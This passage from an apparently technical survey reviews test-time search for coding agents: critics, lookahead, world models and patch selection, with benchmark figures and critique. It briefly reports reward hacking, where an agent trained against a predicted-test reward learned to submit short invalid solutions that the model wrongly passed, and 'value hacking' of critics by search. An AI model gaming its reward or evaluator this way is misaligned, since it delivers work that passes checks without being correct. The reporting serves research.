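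| Selection among 5 runs | 32.27 | 34.0 |
| Selection among 10 runs | 37.6 | not tested |
| Lookahead and selection among 5 | 39.95 | 40.0 |
| Lookahead and selection among 10 | 44.07 | not tested |

With the Qwen-based policy, a single run with lookahead did as well as having the critic choose among five plain runs. With GPT-4o, choosing among five runs worked better than lookahead. The critic had never trained on GPT-4o's trajectories, and its scores stayed flat in the middle of that model's successful runs, which suggests that it was poor at identifying good intermediate steps. Combining the two methods nearly doubled the resolve rate for both models.

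For GPT-4o, lookahead mainly made success more reliable. The average run improved by 7.2 points, but pass@5 rose only from 46% to 48%, which is one more issue solved. The Qwen-based policy's pass@5 rose from 41.8% to 51.2%, so lookahead also helped it solve issues it had rarely or never solved.

The sample is small. With fifty issues, each counts for two percentage points, so the 9.6-point gain from lookahead amounts to about five more solved issues in an average run. The team repeated most tests with ten random seeds and reports standard errors of at most 1.6 points. These errors reflect variation between runs, but not the chance that the chosen issues were unusually easy or hard, which could add a standard error of up to 7 points to a resolve rate of 44%. Comparisons between rows are more reliable because every method was tested on the same issues. The GPT-4o selection results are single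 measurements, and the difference between 34% and 40% is three issues.

The Qwen-based policy resolved 40.8% of all 500 tasks with eight candidates per step and selection among 15 runs, the best result for an open-weights model at the time. Zainullina and colleagues compare this result with other teams' systems but don't report how their own policy scored on the full set without search, so the evidence that search doubled the success rate comes from the 50 issues.

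### When the search exploits the critic's errors

A program that always picks the highest-scoring action will often pick one that the critic overrates. Suppose all the candidate edits are equally good and the critic's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of four scores will then be too high by about 0.10 on average, and the highest of eight by about 0.14. Over many steps, this can lead the agent into bad situations that the critic scores highly.

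Zainullina and colleagues saw signs of this, which they call value hacking. Failed trajectories received higher average scores with lookahead than without it. The benefit of adding candidates also levelled off at eight per step, which they attribute to the critic's limited ability to tell candidates apart. They suggest retraining the critic several times on the misleading trajectories the search finds.

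The same critic also chooses the final patch, and the figures for five runs show no sign that value hacking made that choice worse. Among issues with at least one correct patch, the critic chose correctly for about 77% when the runs were done without lookahead and about 78% when they were done with it. These percentages come from dividing the selection results by pass@5.

### DARS: finishing first, then going back

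A program can also use the results of an action by letting the agent finish and then going back. *DARS* (Aggarwal, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) returns to steps where the agent created a file, added text to one, edited code or submitted its patch. At each one, the model reads up to 50 steps of what happened the first time and proposes three alternatives, and the program continues with the best one.

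The model therefore has hindsight about its original action, but the new action is still a guess. In a test on 20 issues, the agent produced a correct patch for 10 when it could read the whole earlier continuation, 5 when it could read only five steps of it, and 8 when it could read only the original action. With so few issues, a real effect of hindsight would be hard to separate from chance.

Branching only at certain actions saves a lot of computation. With no branching, 31.0% of SWE-bench Lite issues had a correct patch after an average of 27 iterations. Branching at edits and file creation raised this to 49.3% after 81 iterations. Branching at all four kinds of action added only 5.4 points more but took 194 iterations.

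DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, judges the finished patches against a set of criteria. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, at least one candidate was correct for 55% of issues, and the judge's choices resolved 47.0%, compared with 32.7% for a single run. The cost per issue rose from $1.61 to $12.24. With GPT-4o, the share resolved rose from 21.7% to 37.0%, and the cost rose about tenfold, from $0.80 to $7.92. Aggarwal and colleagues list a cost factor of 7.6 for GPT-4o, but that number matches the ratio of Claude's costs. The same comparison gives SWE-Search, a fuller tree search, a factor of 14, so DARS is cheap only relative to that kind of search.

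### SWE-Replay: reusing the start of earlier runs

*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reduces the cost of making ten attempts at each issue. The first attempt starts from scratch. Each later attempt has an even chance of starting from scratch or resuming partway through an earlier attempt, with a new action in place of the old one.

The program chooses steps by rules, without a model to predict which is most promising. It first discards runs whose final patch breaks existing tests. It then groups the remaining steps by the files the agent had explored by then and favours groups with few steps. Within a group, it favours steps where the model wrote many paragraphs of reasoning, on the theory that long deliberation marks an important decision.

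To restore the chosen state, the program applies the changes that the earlier run made to the repository. If the agent's commands appear to have changed anything else, for example by installing a package, the program replays all the earlier actions. Restoring files is quick but cannot bring back a running process, and a replay can produce a different state.

The method uses existing tests and a majority vote to choose the final patch, so it needs no judging model. Antoniades and colleagues had rejected voting because their agents were wrong more often than right. Voting is more likely to work here because these agents resolve most issues in Verified.

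The evidence that SWE-Replay lowers cost is stronger than the evidence that it produces better patches. The two headline figures, a saving of up to 17.4% and an improvement of up to 3.8%, come from different models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resolve rate on Verified rose from 58.0% to 60.2%, a relative gain of 3.8% or 11 more issues out of 500, while the cost fell by 13.2%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the cost fell by 17.4%, from $2.88 to $2.38 per issue, and the resolve rate rose from 75.4% to 75.6%, or one more issue. With Devstral-Small-2, a small open model, SWE-Replay solved about two more of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro at 3.1% lower cost. The same model had by far the largest gain, from 31.0% to 38.0%, on 300 tasks in several programming languages.

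Ding and Zhang also tried having a language model score the steps. The agent resolved 54% of 50 issues this way, compared with 56% when the program picked steps at random and 60% with their own rule. These results differ by only one to three issues. The difference in cost is clearer, since the model's scoring added $1.87 per issue to an agent that cost $1.44.

They support the method with a simplified probability argument. Let *p* be the small chance that a fresh run succeeds, and assume that resuming from any step of a correct run always succeeds. The chance that attempt *t* succeeds is then roughly

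½ p + ½ [1 − (1 − p)^(t−1)] P_select

where P_select is the chance of choosing a step from a correct run if the archive contains one. This is higher than *p* when P_select is above about 1/(*t* − 1), the value for a random choice. But the second term counts only issues that an earlier attempt had already solved. Producing the correct patch again makes it more likely to win the vote, without adding to the number of issues that have a correct patch.

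The resumed runs visited rarely explored files more often than fresh runs did, which is evidence that they searched more widely. In one case, the issue text pointed to `message.py`, and the ordinary runs kept trying to fix that file. SWE-Replay found the fault in `utils.py`.

### SWE-TRACE: scoring actions with a rubric

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, return to judging actions before they run. For each issue, a trained model writes a rubric that may name the files likely to matter, the kind of change to expect and a reasonable number of steps. An evaluator then scores each candidate action by how well the run so far plus that action fits the rubric. In the setting that uses the least computation, the program executes only the highest-scoring candidate. The agent's foresight therefore comes partly from a written guess, made before its first action, about where the solution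 lies.

Han and colleagues trained the evaluator on pairs of complete trajectories. In some pairs only one trajectory passed the tests, and in others a language model rated one as having the better process. During a search, however, the evaluator scores unfinished trajectories, which is a different task from the one it was trained on.

Rubric guidance saves time because running commands in a large repository is slow. At each step, it adds only the work of generating and scoring candidates, whereas an agent that does *N* full runs executes every command in every run, including the runs it later discards. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified for a model with 30 billion parameters.

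| Method | Resolve rate (%) | Minutes per issue | Environment executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 63.5 | 22.4 | 70 |
| Parallel full runs | 69.9 | 63.8 | 392 |
| Rubric-guided actions | 71.2 | 36.5 | 128 |

The 1.3-point advantage over parallel runs is only six or seven issues, too few to show that guidance produces better patches. The 43% reduction in time is much clearer. The comparison omits the evaluator's tokens, although the evaluator has to score several candidates against a long history at every step. Executions also rose from 70 to 128, so either the guided runs were longer or the program sometimes executed more than one candidate.

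A model with 4 billion parameters improved much less with the same guidance, from 38.9% to 40.7%. Han and colleagues suggest that a stronger policy gives the evaluator better actions to choose from. The evaluator can only choose among the actions it receives, so if the model never proposes setting `hit` to False, the evaluator cannot select that edit.

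## Can an agent look ahead by predicting what its actions would do?

A critic gives each candidate action one score. An agent can also look ahead by predicting what the environment would return after each action and judging the predicted results. A **world model** makes these predictions. It can be a neural network or an ordinary program that imitates the environment. For the `kernS` bug, a world model would predict what Python would print if the agent made each of the three candidate edits and ran the example from the report. An accurate prediction would expose the edit that returns plain text before the agent changed any files.

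An imagined rollout is a continuation that exists only in these predictions. It doesn't change the real environment, so the outer program has nothing to rewind, and an agent can examine the predicted effects of deleting a database without deleting one. But if the predictions are wrong, the agent may base its choice on results that would never have occurred.

### Imagining one step ahead

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, built a simple planner of this kind and tested it on WebShop, the simulated online shop. At each step it does the following:

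1. A language model reads the current page and the available actions, and names the *K* most promising ones.
2. The world model predicts the page that would follow each of them.
3. The language model reads the *K* actions with their predicted pages and picks one.
4. The program carries out that action in the shop, and the agent continues from the real page.

Proposing and choosing take one model call each and the predictions take *K*, so every step takes *K* + 2 calls. With *K* = 5, that is seven calls where the plain loop makes one. Following each of the five candidates for three steps would take 27 calls: 15 for predictions, 10 to pick the later imagined actions, and two to propose and choose.

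With GPT-4o, the plain loop succeeded on 19.0% of 200 shopping tasks and the planner on 26.0%, a difference of 14 tasks. With Qwen3-8B, success rose from 14.5% to 24.0%, but according to an appendix, the planner in these experiments was the larger Qwen3-32B. If the larger model made the choices, the fairer baseline is Qwen3-32B's plain-loop score of 16.5%, which reduces the gain from 9.5 points to 7.5. Some of the gain could also come from explicitly considering five actions, regardless of what the predicted pages contained.

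### How errors grow with depth

The world model in this test was Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on recorded shopping sessions. Given a real history and an action, it reproduced the next page exactly in 79% of held-out cases. Suppose that a useful rollout needs every page to be exact and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance that a rollout of depth *d* contains no error is then 0.79 to the power *d*:

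| Steps imagined | Chance that every page is exact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 9% |

The typical task takes about ten steps. The calculation is too pessimistic because many errors are harmless, such as a wrong price on a product the agent would never buy. But it is also too optimistic, because the 79% comes from predictions that started from real pages. In a rollout, each prediction after the first builds on earlier predicted pages, which may already be wrong.

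Huang and colleagues show how this can go wrong in TextWorld, a text adventure. In one game, the agent had to put a lettuce on the kitchen stove, which took eight steps in the real game. In the predicted game, the agent walked from the kitchen to the living room, and the world model then predicted that there was no way back. Later, the world model gave the bedroom's description for the living room. The agent wandered between rooms until it reached the 50-step limit.

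Errors can also make the predicted world too easy. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, solved none of 200 TextWorld tasks in the real game but appeared to solve 85 in the predicted one. A planner can exploit such errors in a world model, just as the one-step lookahead of Zainullina and colleagues exploited its critic's errors.

### Errors that change the next action

A predicted page can closely resemble the real one and still be useless. If the world model leaves out the shirt the customer wants, nearly all the text is correct, but the agent cannot buy the shirt. Huang and colleagues tested this by removing either the target product or irrelevant products from pages. A common measure of text similarity gave 0.97 to pages without the target product and only 0.86 to pages without irrelevant ones. GPT-4o, judging how well the content had survived, also wrongly scored the pages without the target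 product higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.47.

Their alternative measures whether a prediction would lead an agent to act as it would on the real page. A fixed reference model reads both versions and computes ℓ, the average log-probability per token of the action *a\** that an expert took next. The reward is

R = −|ℓ(a\* | predicted page) − ℓ(a\* | real page)|

R is 0 when the expert's action is equally likely on the real and predicted pages. If ℓ is −0.1 on the real page and −2.3 on a prediction that lacks the shirt, R is −2.2. The absolute value also penalises predictions that make the expert's action more likely than it is on the real page, which helps keep the predicted world from being too easy. Training with this reward cut the small model's false successes in TextWorld from 85 to 19.

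The reward helped planning much less. With the retrained world model, the planner solved three more WebShop tasks in the Qwen test and one more with GPT-4o. These differences are too small to show that the new training improved lookahead.

### Letting the agent choose how far to look

A fixed lookahead depth wastes computation on easy steps and may be too short for hard ones. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose a depth at each step, from 0 up to a maximum of 5 on ALFWorld, the game about household chores. At depth 0, the agent acts immediately. Otherwise, it picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, and they repeat this until they reach the chosen depth. The agent then reviews this single imagined future for progress and obstacles and picks its real action, which may differ from the first one it imagined.

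In the version without further training, a prompt asks the agent for the depth. In the trained version, a small added layer predicts it. Recorded expert runs don't show how far the expert looked ahead, so Liu and colleagues label each step with the depth *k* that maximises

log p(a\* | state, imagined future of depth k) − λk

Here *a\** is the expert's action and λ is the penalty for each imagined step. Suppose the log-probability is −1.5 without lookahead, −0.7 at depth 2 and −0.6 at depth 4. With λ at 0.2, the scores are −1.5, −1.1 and −1.4, so the label is 2, the depth with the highest score. The agent learns to imitate both the actions and the depths, and is then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success and penalises imagined steps.

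The benchmarks include ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, and StableToolBench, which tests the use of software tools. The table gives success rates in percent for agents based on Qwen3-8B. Imitation training means fine-tuning on expert runs, with no lookahead.

| Benchmark | Plain loop | Lookahead, agent untrained | Imitation training | Lookahead, agent trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
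| ALFWorld | 19.3 | 41.4 | 70.7 | 88.6 |
| ScienceWorld, seen tasks | 9.8 | 20.6 | 56.7 | 61.9 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen tasks | 8.6 | 19.9 | 49.7 | 57.0 |
| WebShop | 18.6 | 25.3 | 52.3 | 68.1 |
| StableToolBench | 26 | 35 | 42 | 68 |

Extra computation explains much of the untrained agent's improvement. In a control with a similar budget, the agent generated several candidate actions and chose among them without predicting future states. It solved 36.4% of ALFWorld tasks. Lookahead added 22 points to the plain loop, and the control gained 17 of those without a world model. Prediction added the other 5, or seven tasks out of 140.

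The remaining difference may not come entirely from foresight either. The agent in this version had no training on the tasks, but its world model had learned from expert runs and from another agent's practice in the same game, which gave the agent knowledge that the control lacked. When Liu and colleagues replaced the world model with DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without that training, the agent did noticeably worse. The improvement was also uneven across chores. The success rates for each kind imply that 27 of the 31 extra tasks involved finding objects and putting them somewhere. Lookahead did not improve the success rate on tasks that involved heating an object.

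For the trained agent, the same kind of control scored 78.1%, 10.4 points below the full agent. Without the reinforcement learning stage, the agent scored only 71.4%, barely above imitation training alone, so its success depended on this extra practice as well as on predicting what its actions would do.

The experiments confirmed that looking further ahead does not always help. As the agent predicted more steps, the predicted states contained fewer correct facts, and the success rate peaked at three steps. Choosing how far to look ahead at each step gave better results than any fixed depth and took less computation. Monte Carlo tree search over predicted states, a more elaborate method, reached only 25.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 41.4% for predicting a single future.

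### Predicting what code will print

The output of a command in a software project is harder to predict than the pages of a simulated shop, which follow a few templates, because it can depend on any line of the code, the installed packages and the state of the machine. For research on this problem, the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team released Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters (*CWM*, 2025). The team trained it on many recorded actions and results from Python interpreters and from agents working in Docker containers. The model can simulate a Python program one step at a time, and the team reports early signs that this helps it reason about code.

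Other researchers apply the idea to the whole terminal. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to reproduce the exact screen that a Linux terminal would show after a series of keystrokes, given a snapshot of the container. Another agent can then use the model in place of a real terminal for reinforcement learning. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives its model almost the same task. Exact output is a strict target, but a predicted test log may still match the real one in every line except the one that reports a failure. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness with shopping pages.

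### SWE-World: judging patches without running the tests

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse an agent performs when predictions replace real execution. The system still reads and edits real files, because these operations take little compute and an invented file could badly mislead the agent. When the agent runs a program or a test, one model predicts the printed output, error messages and exit code. When the agent submits a patch, a second model predicts a report on the hidden tests and a pass or fail verdict. Sun and colleagues trained both models on records from real Docker containers.

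An agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues when it received the real output of its actions and 60.2% when it received the best model's predictions instead, a difference of 41 issues. With a smaller prediction model, which had 32 billion parameters instead of 72 billion, the agent resolved 55.2%. In these runs the agent chose each action before it received the predicted output, so the figures measure the quality of the predictions and not the value of lookahead.

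Predictions worked better as a source of training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on 5,700 runs with predicted output and the other on 5,700 runs with real output. The first resolved 52.2% of issues and the second 51.4%, a difference of four issues.

The best-known result comes from ranking finished patches. An agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B resolved 55.0% of Verified with one attempt per issue. Sun and colleagues then gave it eight attempts per issue, had the second model predict a test report for each patch three times, and submitted the patch with the best average verdict. This resolved 66 more issues, raising the rate to 68.2%. Choosing among eight attempts with either of two existing evaluators, which score the agent's trajectory without predicting tests, resolved about 59.5%.

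This use of prediction judges finished patches and doesn't guide any single step, so it is selection among attempts and not lookahead.

The ranking model's prompt also contains the hidden tests and the human-written fix, which an agent fixing a new bug would not have. Anyone with the hidden tests could run them on all eight patches and pick a correct one whenever one existed, so the prediction saves only the work of building a container to run them in. The 68.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how much predicted tests would help in ordinary use, and the comparison with the other evaluators is uneven.

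Even with the answer in its prompt, the ranking model agreed with the real tests on only 75.4% of finished runs, and the larger version on 77.0%. In a smaller comparison, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict raised the model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. When Sun and colleagues used a version without reasoning to supply the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the model wrongly passed.

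### Should an agent have to write its own simulator?

A world model can also be a program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that calling a language model for every predicted step is very slow. Some systems therefore have the language model write code that imitates the environment. The code can simulate many steps quickly, and the agent can test it against what has already happened.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether predicting the results of its actions helps a capable coding agent. The agent played 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game. Simulated actions don't count towards that total, so the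 scoring should favour prediction.

All the agents ran on Codex CLI and differed in what they had to maintain:

- The **textual** agent kept a written description of the game's rules.
- The **executable** agent also kept a simulator and planning code.
- The **simplification** agent did the same, with regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The **verification** agent also received templates and checking programs. These replayed all its past actions in the simulator and compared every predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell.

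The table gives the average scores, where "high" and "xhigh" are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Model and setting | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

On its own, the requirement to keep a simulator lowered the score in three of the four settings. The verification agent scored highest in all four, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual agent. Its lead can't be credited to verification alone, since it also had the templates. A stronger model or more reasoning usually changed the score more than any of these requirements did. The four agents' average score rose from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest.

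Each agent played each game only once, so one bad run could move an average by up to four points. In one game, the verification agent with GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 4.8 while the textual agent scored 90.6. Differences of two or three points between columns are therefore weak evidence.

Rodionov repeated the comparison of the textual and verification agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the xhigh reasoning setting, the verification agent scored 99.0 and completed all 183 levels, while the textual agent scored 92.3 and left five unsolved. At the highest setting, both completed every level, with scores of 98.8 and 96.0. The textual agent used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and less than a third of the verification agent's tokens. Rodionov concludes that a strong enough agent can complete these games efficiently without the required simulator, the simplification prompts or the replay checks.

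That conclusion covers only the public games, which the benchmark's makers describe as an easier demonstration set. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did, so their training data may include them. The textual agent could also write and run short scripts at any time, so the experiment tested the effect of requiring an agent to maintain a simulator, not the value of prediction in general. An agent without that requirement may still have predicted the effects of its moves, in its reasoning or in temporary code.

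### When to predict and when to run the command

For most steps in a small bug fix, running the command is better than predicting its result. The example command from the `kernS` report would probably finish in seconds, and its output would be correct. A prediction needs a model call and may be wrong. In a timing test by Liu and colleagues, imagining futures took a median of 7.8 seconds per step. If the agent may want to undo the command's changes, a sandbox such as the one by Dong and colleagues can restore the earlier state in milliseconds.

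Prediction becomes more useful when actions are slow. Suppose an agent has five ideas for improving a machine-learning model, and each takes two hours to test. Testing them one after another takes ten hours. If the agent can predict each result in a minute and then run only the most promising idea, it needs about two hours and five minutes. The predictions don't have to be very accurate to be useful, because the agent will discover a bad choice when it runs the idea. *MLE-World* (2026) is a world model for this situation that takes a complete machine-learning program and predicts what it would print, along with separate fields that make it easier to tell whether the run would crash. Each candidate program is self-contained and needs only one prediction, so errors don't build up from step to step.

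Prediction also makes sense when real actions count against the agent, as they do in the ARC-AGI-3 games, or when they are irreversible. An agent that plans several such actions can limit the damage from a wrong prediction by comparing each real result with the predicted one and stopping at the first mismatch. Rodionov left such a program in the verification agent's workspace, though the prompts never mentioned it. The check comes only after an action has taken effect, so for a single irreversible step, such as sending an email or deleting a customer's data, the agent has to rely on the prediction or ask a person first.

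## Are the gains due to lookahead or to more attempts?

Most search programs let an agent look ahead, but they also give it more attempts and a judge of its work, so a higher resolve rate could come from any of them. Splitting the gain into coverage (from more attempts), selection (from the judge) and foresight (from lookahead) makes the cause easier to identify.

Coverage is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, which pass@k measures. Selection is how often the evaluator picks a correct attempt when there is one. Foresight, the only one of the three that requires lookahead, improves the attempts themselves because the agent or the outer program makes a better choice before it can see the result. For example, if an agent works on the `kernS` bug three times, coverage means that at least one run finds the right edit, and selection means submitting that run's patch. With foresight,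 the agent or the outer program would reject the empty-string edit before the agent built on it, so more of the runs would succeed.

### Five attempts at a 30% task

Suppose every attempt at every task has an independent 30% chance of success. Five attempts then include a correct one 83% of the time, but the agent's score depends on which of the five it submits. An agent that picks at random scores 30%, the same as with a single attempt, while one that always recognizes a correct attempt scores 83%.

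A fair judge lands somewhere between. Suppose the program has tests that every correct patch passes, but that a share *q* of wrong patches also pass, and it submits one of the passing patches at random. If *p* is the success rate of one attempt, the chance of submitting a correct patch after *k* attempts is

[1 − ((1 − p)(1 − q))^k] × p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The first factor is the chance that at least one patch passes the tests, and the second is the share of passing patches that are correct. With *q* at 20%, five attempts give a score of 64%.

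More attempts raise the first factor towards 1 but don't change the second, so with these tests the score can never exceed 68%. The limit is much lower on hard tasks. If only 5% of attempts succeed, fifty attempts include a correct patch 92% of the time, but the agent submits a correct one only 21% of the time. This is because wrong patches that pass the tests outnumber correct patches by almost four to one.

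The table shows percentage scores for five attempts. In the mixed column, attempts succeed 90% of the time on a quarter of the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, which still averages 30%. In the last column, better early choices raise the success rate of each attempt to 40%.

| How the program chooses | Every task at 30% | Mixed difficulty | Every task at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30 | 30 | 40 |
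| With tests that 20% of wrong patches pass | 64 | 46 | 75 |
| With a perfect judge | 83 | 56 | 92 |

Better early choices raise the expected score even if the program picks a finished patch at random, whereas extra attempts help only if it picks better than chance. Comparing the average score of finished runs with and without lookahead, before selecting among patches, therefore separates the two effects. In this comparison, the one-step lookahead of Zainullina and colleagues raised GPT-4o's average score by 7.2 points, so that gain came from lookahead rather than extra attempts.

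Real tasks look more like the mixed column. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, had two models attempt thousands of training issues 3 to 12 times each, and found that the models solved most issues either every time or never. The agent they then trained resolved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified in a single run. Its pass@8 was 76.2%, but would have been above 99.9% if its attempts had been independent and all tasks equally hard.

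### More runs and longer runs

The simplest way to use more computation is to run the same agent again. According to *Beyond Discrete Search* (Bystroński, Piotrowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of solved tasks. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) applied repeated sampling to SWE-bench and scored 57.4%.

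An agent can also spend the computation on one longer run. Most of the successful runs that Song and colleagues collected took between 20 and 60 turns, and the success rate fell steadily as runs got longer. Extra turns may still help, since the drop could reflect hard issues, which take longer, and stuck agents, which tend to continue until they reach the limit.

A tight step limit can lower an agent's score. Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, resolved 53.6% of Verified with 250 steps per task and 45.2% when Bystroński and colleagues allowed it 100. They used a compressed version of the model, so the limit may not account for the whole difference. If the plain loop often runs out of steps, some of the apparent gain from search may only make up for that shortage.

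### A search that used the hidden tests

Bystroński and colleagues report one of the largest gains from search on SWE-bench Verified, from 45.2% to 70.2%. Their program varies the agent's overall strategy instead of its individual actions. It runs Devstral-Small three times, summarizes the strategy behind each attempt, and turns the summaries into vectors. It then tries nearby vectors for up to 50 rounds. For each vector, a model writes a strategy influenced by it, and the agent makes a complete attempt with that strategy.

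The program scores each attempt by the share of the bug's failing tests that now pass, plus one sixtieth of the share of previously passing tests that still pass. These are the hidden tests that grade the benchmark, so a correct patch always gets the top score. The 70.2% is therefore coverage, the share of bugs for which the search found at least one correct patch. It is an upper bound on what the same search could score with an ordinary evaluator, which would not have the hidden tests.

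A smaller experiment separates the effect of strategy search from that of extra attempts. On 50 tasks that the agent had not solved in its first three runs, 50 more plain runs per task solved 17, and 50 rounds of strategy search solved those 17 and six more. Both methods used the hidden tests to check each attempt. If plain runs did equally well on all 274 unsolved tasks, repeated attempts with this check would account for about 19 of the 25 points gained, or about three quarters.

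The comparison may still be unfair to plain runs. The agent ran at temperature 0, the least random setting, so repeated runs may have differed little. The full search also had diminishing returns, as repeated sampling does. It solved 45 more tasks between rounds 5 and 20 and 26 more between rounds 20 and 50, or roughly 20 per doubling of rounds in both cases.

### Choosing among finished runs

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a test of selection with no search inside the runs. Several copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model, attempt a task independently, and the same model then compares the finished runs in pairs. It grades both runs on how well they follow the task description, whether their output indicates success and whether errors remain. It grades each pair in both orders, because models can favour whichever run they read first. If the average scores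 are R_i and R_j, the probability that run *i* is better is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_i − R_j)))

The program submits the run with the highest average probability across its comparisons.

With three attempts per task, this raised the resolve rate by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified (only five or six tasks), 2.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. With five attempts, the gains were far larger, at 9.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 9.9 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks.

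The number of attempts doesn't fully explain this difference. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, three attempts were enough for a gain of 8.3 points, about 70% of what a perfect judge would have gained. NVIDIA gives no perfect-judge score for the SWE-bench versions, so the small gains there could mean either that a task's three attempts usually all passed or all failed, or that the judge couldn't tell good patches from bad ones.

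Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, select a patch without asking a model to judge it. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. For each finished patch, the method records which experts the model uses on the least predictable quarter of the tokens, then submits the patch whose record is most similar to the others. Unlike the system in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (2026), it doesn't need summaries of the runs. It also doesn't run the patches.

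Choosing a patch by routing agreement, the internal signal, worked barely better than comparing the patches' text. On average over six configurations of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models, routing agreement resolved 48.2% of tasks, choosing the patch whose changed lines most resembled the others resolved 48.0%, and choosing at random resolved 44.9%. The two selection methods both favor the most typical patch, so, like majority voting, they tend to miss the correct fix when it is unusual.

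Chen and colleagues also use routing during a run. At each step, the agent samples 16 candidate actions and, until it starts writing a patch, takes the one whose routing least resembles that of its recent actions. On 80 hard tasks, this raised the share of runs that produced a patch from 79% to 94%, so part of the improvement in coverage came from having fewer runs end without one.

Agreement was better at identifying promising short edits than long ones. When the program compared edits proposed at the same step, one that led to success scored above one that led to failure 69% of the time for short edits, but only 52% of the time for long edits, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

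Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, compared ways of choosing among eight runs per task from two recent open models. The best method for judging finished runs was their own baseline, in which a language model writes scoring criteria for each task after seeing the different attempts. The next table gives each selector's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified, in percent, and the last column gives the share of the possible gain that the selector achieved.

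| Agent | Runs | Random choice | Selector | Perfect judge | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Yao and colleagues) | 8 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 76.2 | 27% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (Yao and colleagues) | 8 | 64.5 | 69.4 | 78.6 | 35% |
| gpt-oss, average (Chen and colleagues) | 4 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 60.9 | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Chen and colleagues) | 4 | 41.7 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 39% |
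| SWE-Master (Song and colleagues) | 8 | 61.4 | 70.8 | 76.2 | 64% |

SWE-Master's selector did much better than the others. Like SWE-World's, it relies on a language model that predicts execution feedback. SWE-World's ranking model had the hidden tests in its prompt, and if SWE-Master's did too, 70.8% overstates how well it would choose on a new bug. The other selectors achieved between a fifth and two fifths of the possible gain. Even a very good selector might not achieve all of it, because some patches pass the hidden tests by guessing an unstated detail.

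### When more attempts make the result worse

A weak evaluator can do more harm than the formula for imperfect tests suggests. As with the value hacking that Zainullina and colleagues saw, choosing the attempt with the highest score favours attempts that the evaluator overrates, and each new attempt adds another chance of such an error. The resolve rate can therefore fall as attempts increase, even though coverage rises.

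In Yao and colleagues' experiments, OpenHands Critic, a model trained to predict success from a partial run, scored runs after 60 steps. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, the runs it chose resolved 61.8% of tasks when it had four to choose from and 60.4% when it had eight. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the rate fell from 65.4% to 63.4%. A perfect judge would have gained 3.2 and 2.2 points, respectively, from the extra runs. Each drop was only a few tasks, but the critic's result fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and cutoff, usually by more than the small drop in the score from choosing at random.

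Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey search with language models in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* and identify two main obstacles, evaluator quality and the amount of computation required. They conclude that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics or code with good tests. Where the evaluator's scores have little to do with correctness, search favors wrong answers that score highly, and extra rollouts can lower accuracy (they cite *When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning? It Depends on the Discriminator*, 2024, where "discriminator" means the evaluator). In such cases they recommend methods that need less computation, such as reranking a few complete answers.

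In coding, the hidden tests are a fairly reliable check, but the agent can't use them while it works. It has to rely on the repository's existing tests, tests it has written itself and a model's judgment. The existing tests often cannot detect the reported bug, and the agent's own tests may reflect its misunderstanding of the issue.

### Judging a run before it ends

Yao and colleagues come closest to measuring foresight in coding agents. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), predicts which unfinished run is most likely to succeed. A language model compares the partial runs and writes criteria for the task, such as whether the agent has reproduced the failure or checked its edit. It gives each criterion *k* a weight w_k and gives each run a mark r_k. The run's score is the weighted average

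s = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

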